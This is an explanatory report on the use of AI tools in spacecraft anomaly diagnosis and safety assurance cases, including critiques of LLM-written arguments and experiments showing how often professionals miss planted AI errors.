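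The Aerospace Corporation, the non-profit whose launch checks the Columbia accident board admired, has built a tool for detecting satellite anomalies with Google's public-sector business. Its *Aerospace and Google Public Sector Collaborate to Modernize Satellite Anomaly Resolution* (2026) presents the tool as a proof of concept for constellations of hundreds or thousands of small satellites. On-call engineers often have to switch between separate screens for the satellite, its payload and the ground network. The tool puts the data from all three in one place, looks for unusual behaviour, compares it with recent events such as payload tasks or space weather, and suggests "potential root causes".

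In the companies' example, a momentum wheel, which spins to help steady a satellite, oscillates only when one particular payload is on. A check against a fixed limit might never detect this. The timing would be a useful clue, but the payload could be shaking the wheel or only disturbing the sensor that measures it.

The announcement includes no detection rate, false alarm rate or count of correctly identified causes, so claims about how well the tool works rest only on its developers' description. The tool is an early demonstration, and operators still evaluate its recommendations and choose the response, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations*.

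NASA's Johnson Space Center is working with Microsoft on a prototype AI agent for crewed flight that flight controllers talk to over the headset. Johnson's chief information officer, Troy LeBlanc, described it in a May 2026 speech (ACT-IAC, *ICYMI ET&I Keynote Dr. Troy LeBlanc*). A flight controller in the main room of mission control may have about four specialists in a back room, each watching part of a system. In the prototype, the AI agent fills one of those specialist roles.

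In a first test, the agent would monitor telemetry and announce problems unprompted, such as a temperature passing its limit. The controller would decide what to do. Ordinary alarms already catch such problems, so the test would show whether a spoken warning gets a faster response, but very little about diagnosis. LeBlanc gave no results.

### Searching the records

Once an alarm looks real, investigators need the design documents, the recent commands and any reports of similar trouble. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center have developed an assistant for this called MERAIDA. Its intended users work in the Mission Evaluation Room for the Orion capsule and advise the flight controllers. In FOX Weather's *NASA unveils Artemis II evaluation room ahead of expected lunar mission*, one of Orion's leads explains that "the operations team is flying the spacecraft" but relies on the engineers who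 designed, built and tested the capsule.

Wang and Delgado, in *The Role of AI in JSC Engineering*, describe MERAIDA as a tool for fault diagnosis, troubleshooting and decision support for the flight software consoles. It uses several LLMs to search Orion's flight rules, issue records and other sources, shows users where its information came from, and runs on local computers. The project has three Orion experts and four people assigned to verification and validation. The slides contain no measured results, so the only evidence so far that it helps with diagnosis is the developers' own claim.

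The European weather satellite operator EUMETSAT has experimented with AI agents for the software in its control centres. *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes one agent, Mofie, that answers questions using requirements, manuals and past anomaly reports. The available hardware was too slow for a chatbot, so users file a question as a ticket and wait for the answer. Another agent, Sara, reads a problem report and outlines steps to reproduce the fault.

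Sara's task is easier to check than most spacecraft diagnosis because engineers can run ground software as often as they like. If the suggested steps reproduce the failure, engineers have evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the agent. Vicente and colleagues say they mainly aimed to learn the techniques, not to build tools ready for operations.

*Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (2025) describes a JPL project that goes beyond search. The team trained a small LLM, Mistral-7B, on discrepancy reports from the Deep Space Network, the antennas that NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. These reports record past anomalies, and the team wanted the model to analyse and classify new ones. It runs on JPL's own servers to keep the data private.

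*Evaluating Large Language Models for Space Operations*, by Schefels, Hartmann and colleagues, reports older trials at the German Space Operations Center. In August 2023, the team loaded papers on anomaly detection into an LLM system and asked it to summarise the different methods. Many answers covered only a few methods, sometimes just one, and some contained errors that only a reader who already knew the subject would notice.

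The team also planted false statements in the documents, such as "Paris is the capital of Germany", to see whether the LLM would follow the documents or its training. The LLM sometimes followed the documents, sometimes gave the true answer and sometimes declined to answer.

These models ran on laptops and are far behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence of today's error rates. The test with planted facts is still worth repeating with any new model, because a satellite's manual may well contradict what is normal for other satellites. Even a perfect search finds only what is in the document store, so it could miss warnings sent by e-mail, as they were on Mars Climate Orbiter.

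### Locating a fault and finding its cause

Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era*, tried AI on almost the whole sequence. They built a working copy of a satellite power system on the ground, injected 17 types of fault and tested their assistant, SpaceHMchat. The results mean something different at each step:

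| Task | What the LLM did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the operating mode | Followed a decision tree that people had written | 50 of 50 correct |
| Detect anomalies | Chose and ran existing detection programs | 250 of 251 tool requests valid |
| Locate the fault | Chose a fault type from a list | 89 percent correct |
| Suggest causes and repairs | Searched documents and wrote an answer | 939 of 965 citations led to a document |

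In the paper's summary, Di and colleagues report a success rate of over 99 percent for SpaceHMchat in "anomaly detection tool invocation", which means that the LLM started the detection programs correctly. They don't count the number of anomalies found as part of SpaceHMchat's performance, because that depends on the detection programs.

The 89 percent accuracy in locating faults does measure diagnosis, and it comes from a test on more than 85,000 samples. But the training and test data appear to come from the same equipment. The prompt also lists the possible fault types, so the model has no correct answer to choose when a new type of fault occurs.

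The team knew what had failed because it had injected the faults, but investigators of a fault in orbit also want to know why it happened. When Di and colleagues asked about an open circuit in the supply to one of the satellite's loads, SpaceHMchat suggested a connector loosened by repeated heating and cooling, or radiation damage to a component, and gave references. The team rated all 50 such answers as helpful, but an answer can be helpful without identifying the true cause, and a reference to a real document may not support the sentence it follows. The team also says that a search by hand would take over 30 minutes, compared with about two for SpaceHMchat, but this looks like an estimate.

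Di and colleagues insist on human control and say that responsibility for a spacecraft can't be transferred to the AI. However, they also want junior staff to handle common faults with SpaceHMchat so that senior experts can concentrate on the difficult ones. Junior engineers would then have to recognise which faults are difficult. They may never do so if the AI's answer contains an error that only an expert would spot, as some of the German summaries did.

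### A battery pack that reads zero

One of SpaceHMchat's published answers gives a good explanation that doesn't rule out another. The satellite is in the Earth's shadow, so it runs on its batteries instead of its solar panels. The current sensor for battery pack 2 reads 0 amps, while packs 3 and 4 deliver 0.34 and 0.35 amps. SpaceHMchat's diagnosis is an internal open circuit in pack 2, a break that stops any current.

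The team had injected the faults itself, so this may well be correct. But if pack 2 were healthy and its current sensor had died, the three sensors would show the same numbers. A short fault tree contains both possibilities:

- Pack 2 reads 0 amps in shadow
  - No current leaves the pack
    - A cell or an internal connection has broken
    - A switch has disconnected the pack
  - Current leaves the pack, but the reading is wrong
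    - The current sensor has failed
    - The channel that carries its data has failed

Other figures in the answer don't settle the question. It gives a power of 16.8 watts at 16.4 volts, or about 1.02 amps. Packs 3 and 4 supply 0.69 amps of that, and the missing 0.33 is about what a healthy pack 2 would add, which seems to favour the dead-sensor explanation. But the answer also gives a total load current of 2.9 amps, which would need nearly 48 watts at the same voltage. The loads may run at a lower voltage, or the two measurements may come from different places.

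Both causes would produce the same three current readings, so the readings aren't evidence for one over the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that current sensors on satellites of this design have failed three times as often as packs have broken. A failed sensor is then three times as likely as a broken pack, both before and after anyone looks at the readings. Listing the readings in detail may make an explanation sound more convincing, but it doesn't change those odds.

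The operators could test whether three battery packs or only two are sharing the load by switching off equipment that draws 0.3 amps and watching packs 3 and 4, whose sensors work. The current from each of these packs will drop by 0.10 amps if three packs share the load equally, or by 0.15 amps if only two do.

| Cause | Packs 3 and 4 before | Packs 3 and 4 after |
|---|---|---|
| Pack 2 has an open circuit | 0.34 and 0.35 A | 0.19 and 0.20 A |
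| Pack 2's sensor is dead | 0.34 and 0.35 A | 0.24 and 0.25 A |

The test doesn't use the suspect sensor. It carries little risk as long as the load isn't essential, because it briefly reduces the demand on the batteries. It assumes that healthy packs share current equally, and a result in between might mean a poor connection rather than a complete break. It only separates the two main branches, so if the currents fall to 0.19 and 0.20, the engineers still have to find out whether a cell broke or a switch opened.

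### From a cause to a command

If pack 2 has failed, the satellite has lost part of its battery capacity, and the operators may have to switch off instruments whenever it is in shadow. If the sensor has failed, they can ignore it and carry on.

Campanelli (2025), at DLR, integrated an LLM agent with a NASA simulator for small satellites. *SatMend* reports that the agent can retrieve documents, analyse telemetry and use command tools, but an operator has to confirm a command before it runs.

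*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tests LLMs on choosing a response to an anomaly when a spacecraft is too far away to wait for advice from Earth. Three LLMs each received ten written anomaly scenarios and picked an action from a fixed list. The team ran every scenario three times at each of two settings, which produced 180 answers but covered only ten scenarios. The team also checked whether the models agreed more on missions that need more autonomy, but had too little data to tell.

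A fixed list of options makes an answer easy to score, but it removes much of the engineer's work. If "switch off a small load and watch the other packs" isn't on the list, the test can't show whether the model would have proposed it. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their answer is right, because they may all have learned the same common explanation.

A better measure is whether people resolve more anomalies with the assistant than without it. Researchers at Texas A&M University tested this with Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant for astronauts. In the laboratory, participants faced five anomalies with it and five without. They resolved more anomalies with Daphne-AT, in less time and with a lower mental workload, but their situational awareness didn't change significantly. The researchers then tested it in HERA, NASA's practice habitat, with eight crews of four that included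 engineers and pilots. The results differed from those in the laboratory, so a gain in a short trial may not carry over to a project's own experts.

### When to stop looking

A busy team could easily close the battery report after SpaceHMchat's first answer, which names a fault, quotes real readings and gives a sensible reason. With more alarms waiting, few people would go back to the fault tree to look for a dead sensor. People also settle on an explanation too early without AI, as shuttle managers did when they decided that Columbia had a maintenance problem before any analysis had begun. An AI tool makes this easier because it gives a complete explanation before anyone has had to think of an alternative.

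The consequences depend on which mistake the team makes. If it blames the sensor when the battery pack has failed, the two remaining packs keep carrying the load of three, and the operators may drain them too far. If it blames the pack when only the sensor has failed, the satellite loses some observing time unnecessarily.

The same tool can also help engineers avoid settling on a cause too early. They can ask it for 15 different ways in which pack 2 could read zero instead of the most likely one. A list that long would probably include the sensor and its data channel, and perhaps something that nobody on the team has seen before. Listing causes is probably the best use of an LLM in an investigation, even if many of its suggestions are poor, because missing a cause can send the whole investigation in the wrong direction, which is worse than spending time rejecting a wrong one.

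A longer list of possible causes may still omit the true one, and it takes longer to check. If each candidate takes half a day, 15 of them take more than a week. Someone who knows the satellite has to decide which to check first, based on how likely each one is, how much harm it could do and how easily a test could rule it out. Before closing the report, the team should run at least one test that could rule out its preferred cause, as the load test could have ruled out the open circuit.

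The closed report then joins the records that later tools search or learn from. If it gives "open circuit in pack 2" as the cause even though nobody ran the load test, a model like JPL's could learn that a zero reading means a broken pack and suggest the same cause for the next satellite.

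## The argument over whether AI output can serve as assurance evidence

A signed anomaly report may later become evidence in an assurance case (safety case). For a large system, this structured argument can run to hundreds of pages, and researchers and tool vendors have proposed that LLMs write or criticise parts of it. For the cold valve, one part might look like this:

- Claim: a broken fuel line will not start a fire in the engine compartment.
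  - Claim: the fuel stops within 500 milliseconds, even at −40 °C.
    - Evidence: in the cold test, the slowest of twenty closures took 262 milliseconds.
    - Evidence: with the sensor, software and electronics added, the total is 482 milliseconds.

A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of such an argument. The doubt may concern a claim (the vapour may ignite sooner than the analysts calculated), a piece of evidence (the test timer may have run slow) or an inference (a test of one valve may not apply to the flight valve, whose seal is from a different batch). Engineers answer a defeater with more evidence or a design change, or record it as a remaining risk.

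### Three kinds of study

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman study safety-critical avionics at NASA's Langley Research Center. They had noticed claims, including one in a Federal Aviation Administration roadmap, that AI could produce certification documents. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they set out to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz".

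In their slides, Graydon and Lehman count 14 works on LLMs and assurance cases, eight of them workshop papers or preprints. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, says that the full NASA review covered at least 42 works, so the slides may use a narrower count. Of the 14, seven proposed using LLMs to write arguments, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate arguments into a formal notation, with some proposing more than one use. Only eight reported a study of whether the idea works, and Graydon and Lehman sort these studies into three kinds.

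Four works used **knowledge quizzes**, which test an LLM on the notation for assurance cases. One team asked 13 factual questions and six that required the model to produce something, such as a goal with two sub-goals. The answers are in online manuals, so the model's training text may have included them. A good score also shows only that the model can use the notation, not that it can write a sound assurance case.

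**Replication checks**, which six works used, test whether an LLM can reproduce something that people have already written. One team, apparently Gohar and Lutz (2024) in the NASA-funded *CoDefeater*, asked GPT-3.5 for defeaters to claims about two systems. Sixty-one claims were about the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams, and six were about whether a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. The team gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time, with no other information about the system.

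Human analysts had written 123 defeaters for these claims. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17. It did poorly on defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim relied on the system detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The analysts questioned whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not generate this defeater.

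Graydon and Lehman object that a model may be repeating examples from its training data. The drone results partly answer this, because the team had recently written the drone argument and the model performed about as well on it as on the other examples. But it contained only six claims. Graydon and Lehman also object that the published examples are small and academic, and leave out much of what real certification requires. The drone argument, which concerns a battery, covers far less than a full safety argument for a crewed spacecraft would.

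The score is also a form of recall. Gohar and Lutz mention that the model produced some redundant and far-fetched defeaters, including ones about budgets, but they don't give the share of its suggestions that were useful, so an engineer can't tell from the results how many bad suggestions they would have to read to find a good one.

Comparison studies test which model or prompt comes closest to a human example. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), two of the authors also rated forty generated assurance cases for "reasonability", which includes whether a case is coherent and contains valid points that the human experts had missed. Such a study can help a team choose a model, but the best model tested may still be unfit for the job.

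Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of the studies shows an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any field. This lack of evidence doesn't show that LLMs fail at the task. Newer models may well score higher on all three kinds of test, but higher scores alone wouldn't answer most of these objections.

### Evidence is more than a document

Graydon and Lehman state three times on one slide that a safety argument is not a big tree, and add that evidence is not an artifact. The tree is the usual diagram of an assurance case, in which claims branch down to documents. An LLM can draw that diagram and attach the right test report to the right claim. But the report supports the claim about the flight valve only if the test chamber reached −40 °C, the timer was accurate, and the tested valve behaves like the one that will fly.

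Those are facts about hardware, and no improvement in LLMs will change that. A better model might detect that the two seals have different batch numbers, which would be very useful, but somebody would still have to find out whether the flight seal is stiffer.

### Text produced without regard for truth

In their harshest argument, Graydon and Lehman use the term "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it, to mean speech or text produced without regard for whether it is true. They cite later philosophers who apply the term to ChatGPT. In *LLMs Are BS*, Lehman writes that such models seamlessly blend true and false statements.

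Their example is a Google search about safety cases for "PES", which presumably stood for programmable electronic systems. Google's AI summary treated it as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. Much of its general material on safety cases was sensible, so a hurried reader who didn't know the abbreviation could have accepted the whole answer.

The NASA report, as quoted in Digitpatrox's *NASA finds generative AI can’t be trusted*, calls LLMs "machines that BS, not machines that think". It argues that they are most likely to mislead in unusual cases, because they repeat patterns rather than reason from principles. For example, an LLM trained on safety arguments for ordinary cars wouldn't recognise that a submersible Lotus needs different reasoning about water getting in.

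This argument depends more than any of the others on what models could do at the time. A current model would probably flag a car designed to go underwater as unusual. Researchers can test this, but they would need harder examples, in which the documents never mention the unusual feature. The warning about style will stay relevant for longer, because a claim can be well written whether or not it is true.

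The argument also applies more strongly to statements than to questions. If an LLM's output includes the statement that the valve is safe, it matters a great deal whether that is true. But a generated question about whether anyone has checked the seal's batch number can be useful however the model produced it.

### Supervising a draft

When an LLM writes the argument, people move from writing it to overseeing it. Graydon and Lehman therefore want researchers to measure the performance of the people and the LLM together. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, so the fact that people make mistakes doesn't show that automation will help.

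An engineer who writes the valve argument must decide what evidence it needs and may come across the different batch number while looking for it, whereas one who receives a finished draft starts from the evidence that the LLM selected. Graydon and Lehman list 14 open questions, including whether people would still notice evidence against a claim and whether they would seek more evidence where they need it.

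The two tasks differ whichever model is used, but how well people supervise may depend on the model, since supervising a draft with one error in a hundred pages is different from supervising one with an error on every page. Only experiments with people can establish how well they supervise, and Graydon and Lehman call for such experiments.

### The cost of thinking

Six of the 14 works aimed to reduce costs. Graydon and Lehman reply that the hard part of an assurance case is the thinking, which nobody can automate away, and that automating the typing may save little. As an invented example, if a team spends 80 hours working out an argument and 20 writing it down, an LLM that does all the writing saves at most 20 hours. If the team then needs 25 hours to check the draft, it has lost time. The slides give no measured figures, so the possible savings are still unknown.

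It is hard to dispute that thinking takes most of the effort, but the claim that nobody can automate it is less certain because it combines an assertion about machines with one about people.

The claim that LLMs can't do the thinking could become false as models improve, but even with a perfect model, the people who sign would still have to understand the system themselves. If an LLM worked out everything about the valve correctly and the propulsion lead understood none of it, she would still have no good basis for signing the waiver or answering a question about it at the flight readiness review.

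### Compared with what?

Graydon and Lehman also ask whether AI should be compared with an engineer who has a checklist, rather than with an engineer working alone, which is the usual comparison. If LLMs have learned common patterns of doubt from their training text, someone could write those patterns down as a checklist for engineers. A checklist costs little, stays the same from one day to the next, and needs only one review by a technical authority for use on many projects.

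In the drone study, GPT-3.5 suggested five plausible defeaters that people had missed. One was outside interference, and the model's example was birds attacking the drone, which sometimes happens. This is impressive for an old model with no information about the drone, but a checklist with the line "interference from outside, including animals" might have prompted the same idea.

A fair trial would give the same assurance case to three groups of engineers, one working unaided, one with a checklist and one with an LLM. Independent experts would then count the serious defeaters each group found and the hours it spent. The comparison would still be needed even though its result could change with each new model.

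Another option is to use an LLM and see what happens. In the passages that Digitpatrox quotes, the NASA report points out that projects can best tolerate a failure on less critical systems, but they also monitor those systems less closely and so learn less from them. A project could partly avoid this problem by giving the LLM an old assurance case whose flaws reviewers have already found, without relying on the answer. This would show how many of the known flaws the LLM finds, though not whether it would find one that everybody had missed.

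### Bloomfield on why the struggle matters

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, who worked with John Rushby of SRI International, spoke at the same 2025 meeting. His talk starts from the weakness of assurance cases written by people, though it wasn't a direct reply to Graydon and Lehman. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether AI would do any better.

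He separates three outcomes of that struggle. Some people produce a good case *because* they struggled with it, others do so despite the struggle, and others struggle and still produce a bad one. If an assurance case is only a document, a project should want AI to remove as much of the struggle as possible. But under the safety principles for UK nuclear sites, safety cases are also a way to show understanding. An engineer who has spent a morning adding up the valve's delays knows that only 18 milliseconds are left, but someone who approves a finished page may not.

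Bloomfield suggests that AI should help people understand the system, and that teams should separate this from producing documents. He also expects the burden of proof to shift. Engineers must now justify using AI, but in future they may have to justify not using it.

That is a reasonable prediction. If trials showed that engineers with an LLM found more serious defeaters than engineers with a checklist, a team that had skipped a check costing a few dollars would struggle to explain why after an accident. But the obligation would depend on such trials, and Graydon and Lehman found that they were missing. Human weakness is a reason to run them, but until they are run it doesn't justify assuming that AI would do better.

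Bloomfield also ran some preliminary experiments. In one, Google's Gemini Pro turned 285 claims from real safety cases into short logical statements, each with a subject, verb and object, and then turned these back into English. The results were:

| Compared with the original | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Small differences, same meaning | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning changed or lost | 36 | 13% |

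One claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations". Another contained no verb, only the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", so the model had to supply one. If it had chosen "is adequate" when the right meaning was "is performed", the translation back into English would also have contained "is adequate". The error might have gone unnoticed because the two translations matched. The difference matters because an assessment that has been performed may have found serious problems.

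A newer model might well reduce the 13 percent, but an engineer would still have to compare each logical statement with the original, as with requirements translated into temporal logic.

### Letting AI raise the doubts

Torin Viger of the University of Toronto also spoke at the meeting, proposing a narrower role in which an LLM only suggests defeaters and engineers judge them. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks an LLM whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The LLM says yes, citing infrared sensors that the car doesn't have, and an engineer who believes it gains false confidence. A mistaken defeater would create false doubt, which Viger says leads to excessive caution rather than a safety problem.

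Three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters. They found that about 52 percent stated concretely what the problem was, where it was and why it mattered, and that about 5 percent were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. Eight practitioners used the method while working on assurance cases and added about 32 percent of the suggestions to their cases. In the practitioners' study, about 23 percent of the defeaters were identified only by people and about 30 percent only by the LLM.

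This is better evidence than the replication checks, because practitioners judged whether the suggestions were useful in their own work. It also shows why people should keep looking for defeaters themselves, since a team that relied on the LLM alone would have missed that 23 percent. But the sample was only eight people, and Viger reports no comparison with a checklist. His collaborators include staff of Critical Systems Labs, which has built the method into its own assurance case software.

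Graydon and Lehman also question what counts as a useful defeater. Some published examples, such as a power failure, are ordinary failure conditions that a hazard analysis should already cover. For the valve, "the power might fail" adds nothing, because VLV-10 already requires the valve to shut when power fails. A trial should therefore count only defeaters that the existing safety analysis missed.

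Viger's claim that false doubt is harmless is too optimistic. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to claims in a project report. Their answers included the general class of the defeater he considered most important, but not the defeater itself. He warns that long lists can obscure the important issues, that the exercise can replace actual thinking, and that it is "somewhat addictive". If a team answers forty suggestions from an LLM and then stops looking, its assurance case will look very thorough because it contains forty resolved doubts, and the false doubts will have led to false confidence.

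Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish are in a second catch. If the first catch is *n₁*, the second *n₂* and the overlap *m*, the estimated population is *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*. If one model lists 40 defeaters, another lists 35, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 20 = 70. The two models together have found 55 of these, so an estimated 15 remain.

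From an overall list of 40, Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70, but he called the exercise speculative and said the numbers were not meaningful. The method assumes the two catches are independent, but LLMs share much of their training text and so tend to find and miss the same things. If the overlap in the example rose to 30 for that reason, the estimate would fall to about 47, and the team would think it had found nearly everything.

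Despite these risks, the strongest case is for using LLMs to suggest defeaters, provided that engineers first make their own list. The practitioners in Viger's study found the suggestions especially useful as a check after a first pass. Engineers can also settle each suggestion with evidence that doesn't come from the LLM.

That last safeguard could weaken as the tools develop. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about using language-processing software to assess the suggestions. This could help engineers sort a long list, but if the software discards suggestions before anyone sees them, engineers will not have judged them all.

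### Pointing to evidence and being evidence

Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, responded to the NASA report by arguing that LLMs can draft safety documents as long as developers constrain them to verifiable sources. Parasoft has a commercial interest in the answer, but the condition is good. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) takes a similar approach by linking AI-generated arguments to evidence and recording where that evidence came from.

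Distinguishing AI output that points to evidence from AI output that someone offers *as* the evidence makes much of the dispute easier to settle. The table applies this distinction to statements an LLM might produce about the valve.

| AI output | How an engineer can check it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| "The slowest cold closure took 262 milliseconds (test report, page 12)" | Open page 12 and the raw data | Points to evidence |
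| "The flight seal may be stiffer than the tested one" | Look up the batches and test the flight seal | Raises a defeater |
| "No requirement is missing a link to a hazard" | Repeat the search | Offered as evidence |
| "The valve is safe enough in the cold" | Rebuild the argument | Offered as evidence |

If the LLM in the first row had made up page 12, an engineer would find out in a minute. The LLM's statement also adds nothing to the evidence, because the test report supports the claim without it. There is no such quick check for the third row, so unless someone repeats the search, the project is relying on the LLM's unverified statement.

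It doesn't matter whether AI was involved at an earlier stage. For example, an LLM might write a short program that calculates the closing times from the raw data. If engineers have checked the program and kept it under configuration control, its result can count as evidence, just as the result of any other analysis can. Bloomfield favours a similar combination, in which a creative model makes suggestions and conventional reasoning or simulation evaluates them.

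AI output could still become evidence under this distinction. If a project had qualified a tool to find missing hazard links, and the signers accepted its measured miss rate, the tool's output "no link is missing" would carry some weight because of those measurements, regardless of how confident it sounded. None of the studies that Graydon and Lehman reviewed provides such measurements for full safety arguments.

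Using an LLM to point to evidence is safer than using it to summarize evidence, but either way it can leave something out. It could cite the cold test correctly and never mention the batch numbers, so the engineer has to check the references and look for evidence that the draft doesn't cite.

Projects should record which parts of an assurance case an LLM drafted, because a later reader may not be able to tell. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that it could be difficult to distinguish AI-generated cases from human ones, for example where the safety requirements are very large. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) applies AI agents to an industrial case under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. When an agent both searches for the evidence and writes the argument, the project should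 also keep a record of the search, so that a reviewer can check which files the agent opened.

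## Experiments on how well people catch AI errors

A record of which files an AI agent opened helps only if somebody reads it and notices what is missing. Nearly every use of AI in engineering documents ends with a person who checks the output and signs, and Graydon and Lehman called for experiments on how well people do this checking. In the basic design, researchers put known errors into AI output, give it to professionals who do that kind of work, and count how many errors they miss.

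A literature search found no experiments on how well spacecraft or aviation engineers catch AI errors, and none on how well reviewers catch errors in hazard analyses or requirements drafted by an LLM. Such experiments may exist, but the closest engineering evidence the search found comes from code review, and most of the other evidence comes from medicine.

Nearly all these experiments are about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, which researchers saw in aviation long before LLMs. People act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems the system failed to flag. A reviewer of the valve waiver would make the first mistake if she believed a summary that wrongly gives the valve 500 milliseconds to close. She would make the second if she didn't ask about the seal's batch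 number because the summary left it out.

### Code review with planted faults

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 professional developers to review short programs in which the team had planted 48 faults. One fault made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for base 16. The developers did 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted fault, which the team passed off as AI output.

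| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Mean time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that the reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Mean confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4 had already flagged 42 percent of the planted faults on average, so the developers who started from its review found very few others. They kept 89 percent of the issues it raised and mostly stayed on the lines of code it had pointed to. The extra issues in their reviews were mostly minor. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that AI slows reviews, but it doesn't support the claim that AI saves time either.

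A current model would probably flag more than 42 percent, but the problem would remain because nothing would direct developers to the faults it missed. The developers who worked without AI also differed more from one another in where they looked, which is useful when several people review the same code.

### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

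Half of the doctors received recommendations with serious, deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the doctors with error-free advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. The training didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

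Checking a draft is closer to what an engineer does before signing. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with each error properly (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the flawed drafts unedited, and 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. No group wrote replies without AI, so the study doesn't show how many errors the doctors would have made themselves.

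The size of an error also affects whether people catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the planted errors, while also rejecting 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the errors that were four points off and 29 percent of those that were two points off. The valve fails its requirement by only 12 milliseconds in 250, so engineers can't rely much on being better at catching large errors.

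Human review can do much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In simulations, clinicians needed about 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice. These results may not carry over to flight readiness reviews, because a doctor who was in the room knows what the note should say, while most people at a flight readiness review were not in the test cell.

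### Would experts at a readiness review do better?

Experienced people catch more AI errors than inexperienced people, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

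Other results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public on an identification task. The cadets switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

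A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied the LLM's assessments into their notes. That comparison did not measure missed errors, so it provides little evidence of how many errors the doctors would have caught.

Like the experts in the encouraging studies, engineers at a readiness review know the subject and have a personal stake in the answer, but they have less opportunity to check it. Anyone at the agency's review who doubts the one-line entry on the valve waiver has to find the full package. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Deadlines may make this worse, although *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, finds the earlier evidence on time pressure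 inconsistent.

The experiments also used far more errors than a good tool would make. When 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong, a careful reader has many chances to become suspicious, but an engineer whose tool is wrong once in a hundred statements may have stopped checking by the time an error appears. None of these catch rates can be taken as the rate at a readiness review, but they are good reason not to assume that an expert who signs has caught nearly every error.

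### Remedies

The remedy with the strongest argument for it is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI-drafted hazard analysis look for the kinds of hazards already listed, spend most of their time checking the list, and doubt themselves when they think of something that isn't on it. Managers who have seen the AI produce the draft in minutes may then give them less time.

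Siddique compares this with three other arrangements. The engineer and the AI can work separately and merge their results, the engineer can finish first and then ask the AI to find gaps, or the engineer can use the AI only for formatting and cross-references. In his mathematical model, all three avoid most of the damage. But his figures are his own estimates, including the 60 to 70 percent of effort he thinks goes into checking. Tufano and colleagues also recommend using an AI review only after a manual one, which fits their results, but they didn't test that order.

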